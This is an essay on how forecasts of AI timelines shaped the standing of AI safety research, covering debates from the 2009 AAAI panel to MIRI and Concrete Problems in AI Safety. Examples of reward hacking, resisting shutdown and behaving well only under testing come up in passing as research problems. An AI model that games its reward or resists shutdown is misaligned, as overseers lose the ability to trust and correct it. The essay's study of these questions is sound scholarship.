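# How forecasts of AI timelines shape which safety research communities are considered legitimate

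## Timelines, legitimacy and the rival explanations of the divide

The scientific standing of research on the dangers of very capable AI has been unsettled since about 2009. The people who do this research study systems that mostly did not exist when they began, and they justify the work partly by forecasting that AI able to do most of what people do may arrive soon enough for preparation to matter. Critics have replied that such AI is too distant to study, that other harms deserve the attention, or that the methods are not scientific, and they have often made all three objections together. When the forecast date changes, critics ought to reconsider the first objection, but the change gives them no reason to reconsider the other two.

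### The vocabulary of forecasts

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, usually given as probabilities over a range of years. In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy put the chance of "transformative AI" within twenty years at 10% or more, though he was highly confident only that it was at least 1%. Forecasts ten years later are far shorter and change quickly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They also expected a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI so good that a company would sooner dismiss its human researchers than do without it, in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August the most bullish of them had put the chance of reaching that milestone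 before 2029 at 50%.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. There is no universally accepted definition, and forecast dates depend heavily on the wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, compares two answers from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Forecasters may also have different events in mind. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right, because one is dating the first capable system and the other its effect on the economy.

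AGI is still a loosely defined term, even as systems have improved. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same of his company's model GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man offered a definition or a test. Some apparent disagreement about timelines is therefore disagreement about what AGI means, and a date for AGI means little without a definition.

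Karnofsky's term "transformative AI" was an attempt to avoid some of this. It means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Such a system need not be general. One that could only read scientific papers, form hypotheses and design experiments might qualify if it sped up science enough. But Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it.

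Takeoff speed is how fast the world changes once AI reaches roughly human ability. On one common measure, takeoff is gradual if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Takeoff speed is distinct from the timeline, since somebody can expect AGI very soon followed by a gradual takeoff, or AGI in sixty years followed by upheaval within months. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. A fast takeoff tends to make that risk look worse because it leaves less time to notice and correct mistakes.

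### Three groups of researchers

Mainstream machine-learning researchers build and study systems that learn from data. They run the large conferences, review one another's papers and do most of the hiring, so their opinion of a new specialty matters a lot.

The AI safety community consists of researchers and funders mainly concerned with severe harm from very capable AI. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces it to the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* later turned their worries into a technical agenda. One of its five problems was reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Much of the community's work is alignment research, which is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend.

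The AI ethics community studies discrimination, labour, surveillance and power in AI systems already in use. It grew out of critical theory, the social study of science and research on biased data. In *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) also cite the influence of investigative journalism, especially ProPublica's study of racial inequality in software that American courts used in pretrial detention decisions. By 2021 fairness research had an established conference, FAccT, while AI safety researchers had none and met in workshops at the big machine-learning conferences.

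Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, sorted them by keyword and mapped who had written with whom. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. The figure held up in their checks against chance, but those checks cannot distinguish hostility from ordinary specialisation, and two branches of chemistry might show a similar split. Their keywords also define safety more broadly than the community described here, including work on robustness by people with no particular view about extinction. In addition, 51% of researchers with two or more papers had published under both sets of keywords. The study is good evidence that the two groups seldom work together, but it provides little evidence about why.

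### Legitimacy and boundary work

A field has legitimacy when others treat it as a proper field of research. The observable signs are funding, publication, jobs, access to officials and the respect of peers. A field can gain money and access to officials well before it gains the respect of peers. An expert quoted in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) complained that at a conference meant to unite the two communities "the safety groups have money and presence". *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), summarising an ethnography of the safety community, describes a small group with outsized influence on policy and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation. Any claim that the field "became legitimate" therefore needs to specify which sign changed.

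The usual term for struggles over such standing is "boundary work", from the sociologist Thomas Gieryn's *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983). Gieryn asked how scientists distinguish science from non-science in practice, setting aside the old philosophical question of what makes science unique. He found that they attribute chosen qualities to science so that some rival activity falls outside it. He expected boundary work where a profession wants to expand into others' territory, shut out rivals, or protect its independence.

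One of his cases is phrenology in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh. Phrenologists held that the brain consisted of separate organs, each serving one mental faculty, and that bumps on the skull revealed the organs' size. Their leading advocate there, George Combe, presented this as an empirical science. The philosopher William Hamilton tested Combe's claim that the cerebellum controlled sexual activity and was larger in men, and found that it was larger in women. Combe answered that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one, and that Hamilton's measurements therefore missed the point. The two men also disagreed about who was fit to judge. Combe told his audiences to look at nature for themselves, while Hamilton challenged him to produce one practising anatomist who would stake a reputation on the theory.

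Combe lost. Edinburgh University denied him its chair of logic, and the Edinburgh School of Arts barred phrenologists from its lecture halls. The Royal Society of Edinburgh rarely debated their questions, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science refused him a phrenological section. Meanwhile, physiological psychologists adopted some of the ideas of phrenology's founder, Franz Joseph Gall, without admitting Combe, which shows that a discipline can accept a subject while excluding its early advocates.

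Gieryn did not think the anatomists were acting in bad faith. They had careers to protect, but they also had a real objection to phrenology, which could explain away any measurement. An argument can be boundary work and still be correct, as the anatomists' case against phrenology was. AI safety is also not the only newcomer to be treated this way. *Insiders and Outsiders in Research on Machine Learning and Society* (2021) applied Gieryn's idea to a dispute closer to AI ethics, over whether the lived experience of marginalised people counts as valid knowledge in machine-learning research. Some researchers tried to widen the field's boundary to include such knowledge, and others tried to exclude it.

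### Four distinctions inside "near-term" and "long-term"

In arguments about AI the boundary has often run along a line of time, with "near-term" problems on one side and "long-term" problems on the other. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that this pair of labels runs together four separate choices, each of them a matter of degree:

- **Capabilities:** whether to study the AI systems of today or much more advanced ones.
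- **Impacts:** whether to study immediate effects on society or effects much further into the future.
- **Certainty:** whether to work on problems that are fairly well understood or on speculative ones.
- **Extremity:** whether to consider harms of every size or to give priority to the very largest.

Researchers can agree on one of these dimensions and differ on another. Meredith Whittaker was first author of the 2018 report of the AI Now Institute, a research group whose work Prunkl and Whittlestone place at the near end of both capabilities and impacts. Jess Whittlestone places her own work near Whittaker's on capabilities, since she too studies current systems and their close successors. They differ on impacts because Whittlestone studies how those systems will affect society in the longer run, for instance whether biased software could lead to inequality that nobody can later undo. Neither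 "near-term" nor "long-term" describes that question properly, and Prunkl and Whittlestone suspected that researchers had neglected it for this reason.

Their other example concerns timelines. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey to show that experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never depended on superhuman AI being close. Etzioni and Bostrom could have agreed on timelines and still disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the danger in advance.

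These objections can be hard to tell apart, as a remark by the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng shows. Ng said that he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. In the version Karnofsky quoted, Ng added that such AI might be hundreds or thousands of years off, so far away that he did not know how to work on it productively. That is a claim about both dates and what research can achieve, though Prunkl and Whittlestone read it mainly as a claim about research.

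### A simple model of priority

A little arithmetic helps to separate the objections. Take a proposed research project and consider each future year *t* in which AI of the relevant kind might arrive. Then

priority = Σₜ (*pₜ* × *hₜ* × *wₜ*)

where *pₜ* is the chance that the AI arrives in year *t*, *hₜ* is the harm the project would then avert, and *wₜ* is the moral weight of that harm. The sum runs over all the years.

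We can treat the next twenty years as a single period and set the harm at stake to 1. A date sceptic thinks there is a 1% chance that the AI arrives in that time and gives the harm full weight, which yields 0.01 × 1 × 1 = 0.01. A value sceptic thinks the chance is 50% but gives the harm one-fiftieth of the weight, perhaps because most of the loss would fall on people not yet born. That yields 0.5 × 1 × 0.02, which is also 0.01. (Longtermism, the view that effects on people far in the future matter greatly when setting priorities, is relevant to this weighting.) If a grant committee supports anything that scores above 0.05, both sceptics vote no, and their votes alone don't show why.

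A change in the forecast reveals the difference between the two sceptics. Suppose new evidence persuades everyone to raise their estimate to at least 10%. The date sceptic's score rises to 0.10 and their vote changes. The value sceptic's estimate is already 50%, so it stays the same, and even certainty that the AI was coming would raise their score only to 0.02.

A method sceptic reaches 0.01 in a third way. This sceptic accepts the 50% chance and the full weight but expects the project to avert only one-fiftieth of the harm, because its claims rest on thought experiments about machines nobody has built. A shorter timeline would do little to raise this score. A convincing experiment could raise it to 0.10 if it persuaded the sceptic that the project would avert one-fifth of the harm.

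The model measures only priority, but a scientist may respect a field without wanting to fund it. Its terms also depend on one another. A slow theoretical project averts little harm if the AI arrives next year, so a shorter timeline can lower the priority of some safety research while raising that of the rest. If the AI is five years away instead of fifty, most of the people in danger are already alive, which removes one common reason for giving the harm little weight.

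### What each explanation predicts

If timelines drive the divide, safety research should gain money, jobs and respect when forecasts shorten and lose them when forecasts lengthen. People with the same timeline should also roughly agree about which work deserves support.

If values drive the divide, the same people should still object even if forecasts shortened by decades, and people who share a forecast should still disagree about whose suffering comes first. The distraction argument, which claims that attention to future catastrophe takes money and concern away from present harms, can rest on such values, but it can also rest on doubts about the forecast. Sarma and colleagues reason that two decision-makers who accept the same forecast, such as a government official and a venture capitalist, may reach different conclusions, but they do not present this as a finding.

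The remaining explanation is that researchers disagree about standards of evidence. If so, a community's standing should depend on the kind of proof it offers, and should rise when its researchers can demonstrate a danger in a working system, even if nobody's timeline has changed. We would also expect people with the same timelines to divide by training and method, both within the safety community and between it and other researchers, and we would expect attacks on the forecasts themselves. A researcher who doubts that anyone can forecast an unprecedented technology will not be moved by a new median forecast. That doubt is reasonable because, as Sarma and colleagues observe, experts have no track record on AGI to check.

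The effects of timelines and evidence are hard to separate because the same event often changes both. A powerful new model shortens forecasts and gives safety researchers something to experiment on. If their standing then rises, either change could explain it. The two explanations are easier to tell apart when forecasts moved without new experiments, or when people with the same forecast still rejected one another's work. Legitimacy can also influence timelines, since someone who joins a respected safety team may adopt its forecast. One later experiment asked forecasters directly for their cruxes, the questions whose answers would change their minds about AI risk.

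A critic may also hold a mild form of every doubt. A 10% chance, half the harm averted and one-fifth of the weight also multiply to 0.01. If that critic's estimate of the chance rose to 50%, the score would be 0.05, equal to the committee's threshold.

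## When distance in time was a reason for dismissal, 2009–2016

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), asked a group of prominent computer scientists to consider how their field might eventually affect society. Because AAAI is a scientific society for AI researchers, the group's findings were about as close as anything at the time to an official view from inside the field. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 panellists, including Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University. The panel also included Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who later became two of the best-known sceptics about AI risk. In February 2009 nineteen of the panellists, Ng among them, met at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had debated the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975.

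### The AAAI panel

The chairs' interim report that August, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), described three subgroups. One examined the pace of AI research and fears of losing control of AI systems. Another covered shorter-term challenges, such as privacy, machines that can explain their reasoning, and the use of AI by criminals or hostile governments. The third considered ethical and legal questions, including who is liable when an autonomous system causes unforeseen harm.

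The panel was sceptical about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves, and about any large-scale loss of control. The subgroup on pace and control suggested telling people outside the field that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It also wanted to return attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges".

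This was boundary work in Gieryn's sense. Horvitz and Selman attributed the fears to the general public, futurists and science-fiction writers, and the only authors they named were Ray Kurzweil and Isaac Asimov. They mentioned research on principles for governing autonomous systems, but added that some readers might see it as a version of Asimov's Laws of Robotics.

The panel nevertheless agreed that more work on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. Some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", so that technical work could establish how likely one was and what risks it carried. The panellists' views differed. According to a newspaper report quoted in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, one of them, David McAllester, thought it inevitable that intelligent machines would one day design better versions of themselves.

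The interim report contains no forecast of when advanced AI might arrive. The panel doubted whether the radical outcomes would happen at all. The chairs mentioned the speed of progress only when explaining why they felt less urgency than the biologists of 1975, who had just learned to modify genetic material and had recently halted their own experiments. AI, by contrast, had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and its researchers openly found the pace a little disappointing.

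### A co-chair's account of what changed

Less than six years later, Selman gave a talk on the same question at a meeting in Puerto Rico. In his slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, he recalled that the panel had favoured careful study but seen no great need for immediate action. The warnings had come from outside AI, and the panellists had found them alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". He reported that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

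Selman's main reason was that machine perception had begun to work. For fifty years, researchers had written planning and reasoning programs on the assumption that perceptual input would come from elsewhere. His example was Stanley, a self-driving car from 2005 that he said drove around "blind". Once machines could see and hear, researchers could use the older techniques. He also pointed to deep learning, whose core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Nobody had predicted its success, and many researchers had given up on neural networks. Google, Facebook and Baidu were also spending on an unprecedented scale.

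Researchers' sense of how fast the field was moving had changed, and their opinion about the danger shifted too, although no new experiments had tested the danger itself. A program that recognises speech is no evidence that a later program will escape control. This favours the view that timelines drive legitimacy. The evidence is one insider's recollection, delivered to a sympathetic audience, though Selman had been uneasy for some time. PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments* records his remark, made for a 2012–2013 survey, that recent successes were "both exciting and somewhat concerning".

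Although researchers agreed that the question mattered, Selman saw no consensus on what to do about it. He thought the biologists had faced an easier problem, because their experiments posed an immediate risk to researchers and the public that physical containment could reduce. AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but they could hardly restrict face recognition or the technology inside self-driving cars. He preferred to build in safeguards, such as provable limits on a system's behaviour or a separate program to monitor it while it ran.

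### The Puerto Rico meeting and its letter

The Future of Life Institute, a new organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held the meeting from 2 to 5 January 2015. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists both AAAI chairs among the scientific organisers, alongside the three founders of the AI company DeepMind. One session covered how and when researchers might create human-level AI, and the organisers left all questions about its consequences until the afternoon. Selman, Bostrom and Elon Musk then spoke on whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction, with Yudkowsky on the discussion panel. People whom the 2009 panel would probably have considered outsiders now shared a programme with leading figures from industry and universities.

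Few people at the meeting seem to have thought that human-level AI was close. Most of the AI researchers there guessed that it would arrive before 2060, then 45 years away, according to an article carried by Pressenza. The article's reason for starting safety research immediately was that the necessary work might take decades.

An open letter followed on 11 January. It had more than 70 initial signatories, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. In the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the signatories called for research to ensure that AI systems "do what we want them to do". They presented the AAAI panel as a forerunner, gave no date for advanced AI and did not mention extinction. Etzioni signed, as did Yann LeCun, head of Facebook's AI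 laboratory, who was also publicly sceptical. Ng is not on the institute's list of prominent signatories. AAAI's magazine then printed *Research Priorities* with a note that nearly 7,000 people had signed, including many AAAI Fellows.

On 15 January Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants, saying he agreed with the leading AI researchers who said safety was important, according to Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015). CSER states that most of it was for technical work and the rest for fields such as economics, law and ethics. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* reports that the institute chose 37 projects, with additional funding from Open Philanthropy. One of them, a $136,000 study of how to keep AI weapons under meaningful human control, had little to do with superintelligence.

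Since 2009, the subject had gained much more funding and respect from peers, two of the signs of legitimacy. Some researchers may have come to Puerto Rico because they expected shorter timelines, but sceptics could also support the letter because it did not require them to accept any timeline. In October, Dietterich, by then AAAI's president, and Horvitz took a similar position in *Rise of Concerns about AI* (2015). They wanted computer scientists to keep investigating a possible loss of control, even if the danger seemed "very small and far in the future", but considered nearer problems more important, including software bugs, cyberattacks and systems that follow instructions too literally.

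### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng's comparison of evil AI to overpopulation on Mars became the most familiar statement of the case against this research. Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, made it in an interview with the news site Fusion. The interview is now available as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, which Siegel (2015) listed on Robohub on 27 February. When asked whether he expected sentient AI within forty years, Ng said, without answering yes or no, that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He pointed out that translation programs had processed nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world and still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it.

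The comparison with Mars followed. Overpopulation there might one day be a pressing problem, with people dying of pollution, but it was not productive to work on it now. He filled in the argument in an answer on the website Quora, reprinted as *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*. Together the two statements amount to this:

1. Current AI offers no realistic path to a system that threatens humanity. Most of its value comes from supervised learning, which needs large amounts of labelled data.
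2. Such a system would require a breakthrough. Nobody can predict when one will come, and the wait may last for centuries.
3. Nobody knows how to work productively on a problem that far away.
4. Worrying about it has a cost today, because leaders spend resources on "a phantom" while AI threatens people's jobs.
5. Researchers should therefore leave it alone and help with the problems AI will cause sooner.

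The two parts of the claim about breakthroughs are in tension, because if nobody can predict a breakthrough, nobody can be confident that it is centuries away. A commenter in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a discussion among people interested in AI safety ("UFAI" is short for unfriendly AI), described the position of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute in similar terms. According to the commenter, the institute did not claim that advanced AI would come soon, only that, given the uncertainty, nobody had grounds to assume there was plenty of time.

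The Mars analogy also assumes a long warning. Before Mars can be overpopulated, people have to land there, build settlements and fill them, and everyone will see it happening. Researchers might get similar warning about AI if takeoff is slow, but a fast takeoff could make the problem urgent before anyone has had time to study it.

The claim about productive work is harder to dismiss, because someone could accept a date of 2040 and still see no useful experiment to run in 2015. Another commenter in the same discussion noticed that Ng's shortest objection was that he saw no fruitful open problem. But the AAAI panel Ng had served on had already proposed one, verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and the open letter came with a document that described many others. Ng was also arguing against the idea of a machine that becomes sentient and turns evil. The researchers he was answering were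 mostly worried about a capable machine that pursues a badly specified goal, which requires neither sentience nor malice.

Ng kept using the comparison to overpopulation on Mars for years. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports it from a conference in San Francisco. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) reported it again, with the added charge that hype about evil AI was covering up the loss of jobs. Etzioni borrowed it in a recorded talk, comparing preventing evil AI to disrupting the space programme to prevent overpopulation on Mars. This version is stronger than Ng's because it implies that safety research would hold back AI.

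### What Müller and Bostrom asked

Both sides wanted to know what AI experts in general believed. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013, and 170 of the 549 people invited replied. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. In a separate question, they were asked to assume that such a machine would exist at some point and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

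| Group | Replies / invited | Median year for a 50% chance | Average probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 / 88 | 2048 | 35% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 / 111 | 2040 | 36% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 / 250 | 2050 | 19% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 / 100 | 2050 | 21% |
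| All | 170 / 549 | 2040 | 31% |

The theorists and the most-cited authors gave median dates only two years apart, but the theorists thought a bad outcome much more likely. The theorists were also about as worried as the artificial general intelligence group, whose median date was eight years earlier. At most, these results suggest that beliefs about timing did not determine beliefs about danger, and that the divide was more between theoretical and technical researchers than between people with short and long timelines. The groups were small, and averages can hide differences within each group.

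Selection is a serious problem here. The invitation told recipients that Bostrom would use the results in his book *Superintelligence*, and people who thought the whole subject confused had reason to ignore it. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, refused to answer, calling the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers, too few to settle anything. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected that 72 of the 170 respondents had attended conferences on building general intelligence and might be expected to predict early dates. When Walsh put the question about dates to 200 authors from mainstream AI conferences, their median year for a 50% chance was 2061. (Later surveys of researchers were much larger.)

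People still used the results in public argument despite these weaknesses. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) relied on the most-cited scientists' answers to report that experts strongly expected such machines this century but found it very difficult to say when.

### From "more than 25 years" to "no threat"

Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, set out to check Bostrom's evidence with a more distinguished sample. In March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, and 80 (41%) answered. The survey had one question, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. Etzioni gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when the Fellows thought "we" would achieve it.

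| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under a headline denying that experts considered superintelligent AI a threat to humanity. According to BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence*, he combined the answers "more than 25 years" and "never" and concluded that for about 92% of the Fellows superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". That supports the headline only if something beyond the foreseeable horizon is not a threat, and he had not asked the Fellows whether they believed that.

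People with very different views also chose the answer "more than 25 years." One Fellow commented that superintelligence was probably centuries away. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, chose the same answer, and he was one of the most prominent people warning about the danger.

Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that the results were consistent with Bostrom's. The numbers support them, since the most-cited authors in the earlier survey typically gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2050, and then only a 50% chance that superintelligence would follow within thirty years. Someone with those views would have answered Etzioni's survey with "more than 25 years". Walsh also found the two sets of answers roughly compatible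 on one reading, but thought Etzioni's question too ambiguous and his categories too coarse for firm conclusions.

The disagreement was not about dates, because Bostrom's argument did not depend on an early one. He also thought the medians in his own survey put too little probability on late arrival. Dafoe and Russell added that Bostrom had asked experts about harm, whereas Etzioni had not. More than half of the most-cited authors who replied put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 15% or higher. Only 29 replied, so this may be as few as 15 people.

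They also asked whether anyone would ignore climate change because its worst effects were more than 25 years away. They warned against confident predictions of delay by citing the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction less than a day later. The example shows that the confidence of eminent sceptics is a poor reason to do nothing, though one case cannot show how often they are wrong.

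Etzioni replied on 2 November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, a concern that a recent White House report had partly eased. He maintained that scientists should judge claims about AI risk by data and that his article had supplied some. He said "time will tell" about the remaining differences, and he did not defend the inference that a distant date means there is no threat.

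### Whether dates were the sceptics' real reason

The simple model of priority sums over all future years, and Etzioni's horizon ends that sum at year 25. Suppose a Fellow puts the chance of superintelligence at 5% in the next 25 years and 45% in the fifty years after that. If today's research would avert the same harm whichever period superintelligence arrived in, and that harm has equal weight in both, stopping at year 25 leaves out nine-tenths of the total. Stopping there makes sense only if today's research would achieve almost nothing so far ahead, or if people living then count for very little. Etzioni argued for neither. Ng did argue that research would achieve nothing, but a date alone cannot establish what research can do.

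There is still good evidence that many sceptics meant what they said about time. Selman describes researchers changing their minds when progress sped up. A commenter in the discussion of Ng's remark summarised LeCun as saying that human-level AI was not near and that important issues would arise when it was. Etzioni told Inverse in 2016 that malevolent AI was a reasonable thing to think about on a scale of fifty or a hundred years. *New article from Oren Etzioni* summarises a list he later published of warning signs that advanced AI was approaching, including fully self-driving cars and AI doctors. Someone using the date only as a convenient argument would have little reason to say in advance what would make him worry.

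The same people also had objections that did not depend on timelines. In *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI*, a collection of sceptical statements, Etzioni rejects the whole scenario on the grounds that it confuses intelligence with autonomy, since a smart machine need not have goals of its own. He also told GeekWire that the notion of existential risk "has no foundation". LeCun complains in the same collection that most people who ask about AI removing its own safeguards are not AI researchers, which is a point about who may speak for the field. Dietterich and Horvitz, who were much friendlier to safety research, doubted an intelligence explosion because computational complexity limits what any learning algorithm can do, whenever it is built.

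Ng's later record weakly supports the same conclusion. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, submitted years afterwards to the US Senate's AI Insight Forum, he still called fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped". Forecasts had generally shortened by then, but his own may not have.

Distance in time was a sincere reason for giving the problem low priority, but the sceptics often also used it to deny that the problem existed, which it did little to support. The argument may have been attractive because timelines were easy to turn into a survey question, unlike the disputes over autonomy, badly specified goals and the value of early research. Etzioni wanted data to settle the matter, but the data he and his critics argued over were researchers' opinions, and nobody in the exchange offered an experiment.

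## Mathematical theory or experiments on existing models: the dispute inside alignment research

While Etzioni and his critics argued over survey answers, researchers who already took the danger seriously disagreed about what work would reduce it. Some wanted a mathematical theory of reliable reasoning before anyone built a machine more capable than its designers. Others wanted to run experiments on the learning systems companies and universities already had. The two camps differed about timelines and about what would count as good evidence that a system is safe. A difference in values explains little of their dispute, since both feared the same catastrophe.

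### MIRI's theory of reliable agents

The mathematical camp was based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. By its own account (MIRI, 2024), the institute originally aimed to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to believe that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From 2013 it concentrated on "agent foundations", the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner should learn and decide.

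MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* introduced the programme in December 2014, along with six supporting papers. In the agenda itself, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein wrote that a smarter-than-human system should reliably pursue the goals it has, that those goals should be good, and that the system should cooperate when its programmers try to correct their mistakes.

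Soares and Fallenstein doubted that testing could ever establish that a highly capable system would behave well. In a 2002 experiment, an automated search for an oscillating circuit produced one that used the tracks on a motherboard as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. Nobody would have found that solution in a simulation that left out radio waves. A far more capable system might behave well in every test and then find a strategy that no tester had imagined, so Soares and Fallenstein also wanted a formal account of why anyone should expect it to behave well.

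Soares and Fallenstein hoped to do for general intelligence what Claude Shannon had done for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe had argued that no machine could play the game, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. Shannon showed in 1950 how a machine could do it in principle, by searching the tree of possible moves. The full tree is far too large to search, but without the idea of a tree it would be hard to explain why a practical shortcut should work.

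One of the problems Soares and Fallenstein posed shows how far they had to go. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff had described an ideal learner that receives data one bit at a time, considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, and gives a program *n* bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so that simpler explanations count for more. This learner stands outside the world it predicts, but a real AI system runs on hardware inside that world, and its own actions can change the hardware. Soares and Fallenstein asked what the learning problem is for such a system and how to score its performance, but they did not have an answer.

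The agenda included similar questions about how a system should make decisions, how it should reason under uncertainty about facts that follow logically from what it knows but take too long to work out, and how it can trust a successor more intelligent than itself. A smaller problem was to find preferences that make a machine shut down when somebody presses its off button, without giving it a reason to press the button itself or to stop others from pressing it.

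Soares and Fallenstein gave no date for advanced AI. They expected their research to help whether such systems arrived "in ten years or in one hundred years", and they thought starting too early was much less risky than not preparing. But the theory could help only if it was ready in time and the builders of AGI used it. They thought developers might reach superintelligence with poorly understood rules of thumb, and that probably nobody could align such a system afterwards. So the plan required either that AGI take a long time to arrive or that developers build a different kind of AI. In 2017 MIRI began trying to develop a different kind, with largely unpublished work on foundations for AI that would not depend on gradient descent, the method of training a neural network by making many small corrections to its internal numbers.

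### Problems that needed no date

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, offered mainstream researchers an easier way into the subject. The six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended, and illustrated five kinds with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

- It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room (side effects).
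- It earns its reward for a tidy office by switching off its own camera (reward hacking).
- It has to tell a stray sweet wrapper from a stray phone, although its owners can answer questions only occasionally (scalable oversight).
- It experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop into an electrical socket (unsafe exploration).
- It applies habits from an office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

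This argument does not depend on when AGI will arrive. Amodei and colleagues wrote that people could discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligence, and that invoking it could lead to imprecise speculation, as critics had complained. They expected the problems to matter more as systems became more autonomous, but a reader who rejected that forecast could still run experiments on the five research problems they described.

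They were also redrawing the boundary of the field, since some of their subject matter was the same as MIRI's. Soares and Fallenstein had asked how to give a machine an incentive to have a low impact on the world. Amodei and colleagues treated this as the problem of side effects and discussed methods that a student could program. A designer might penalise the robot for any difference between the room now and the room at the start, but then the robot would also resist changes that other people made. It is better to compare the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing is dangerous when the robot is carrying a heavy box. This version looked more like ordinary machine learning without anyone having to change their forecast, and the discipline could accept the problem without accepting its early advocates, as with phrenology.

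### Christiano's case for prosaic AGI

Paul Christiano, one of the six, challenged MIRI more directly that November. He asked what would happen if people built "prosaic" AGI, which matches human behaviour without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. Such a system would probably learn by reinforcement, in which training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Developers can reward things they can measure, such as profit, but Christiano saw no ready-to-use method for making a powerful system act on what its owners actually wanted.

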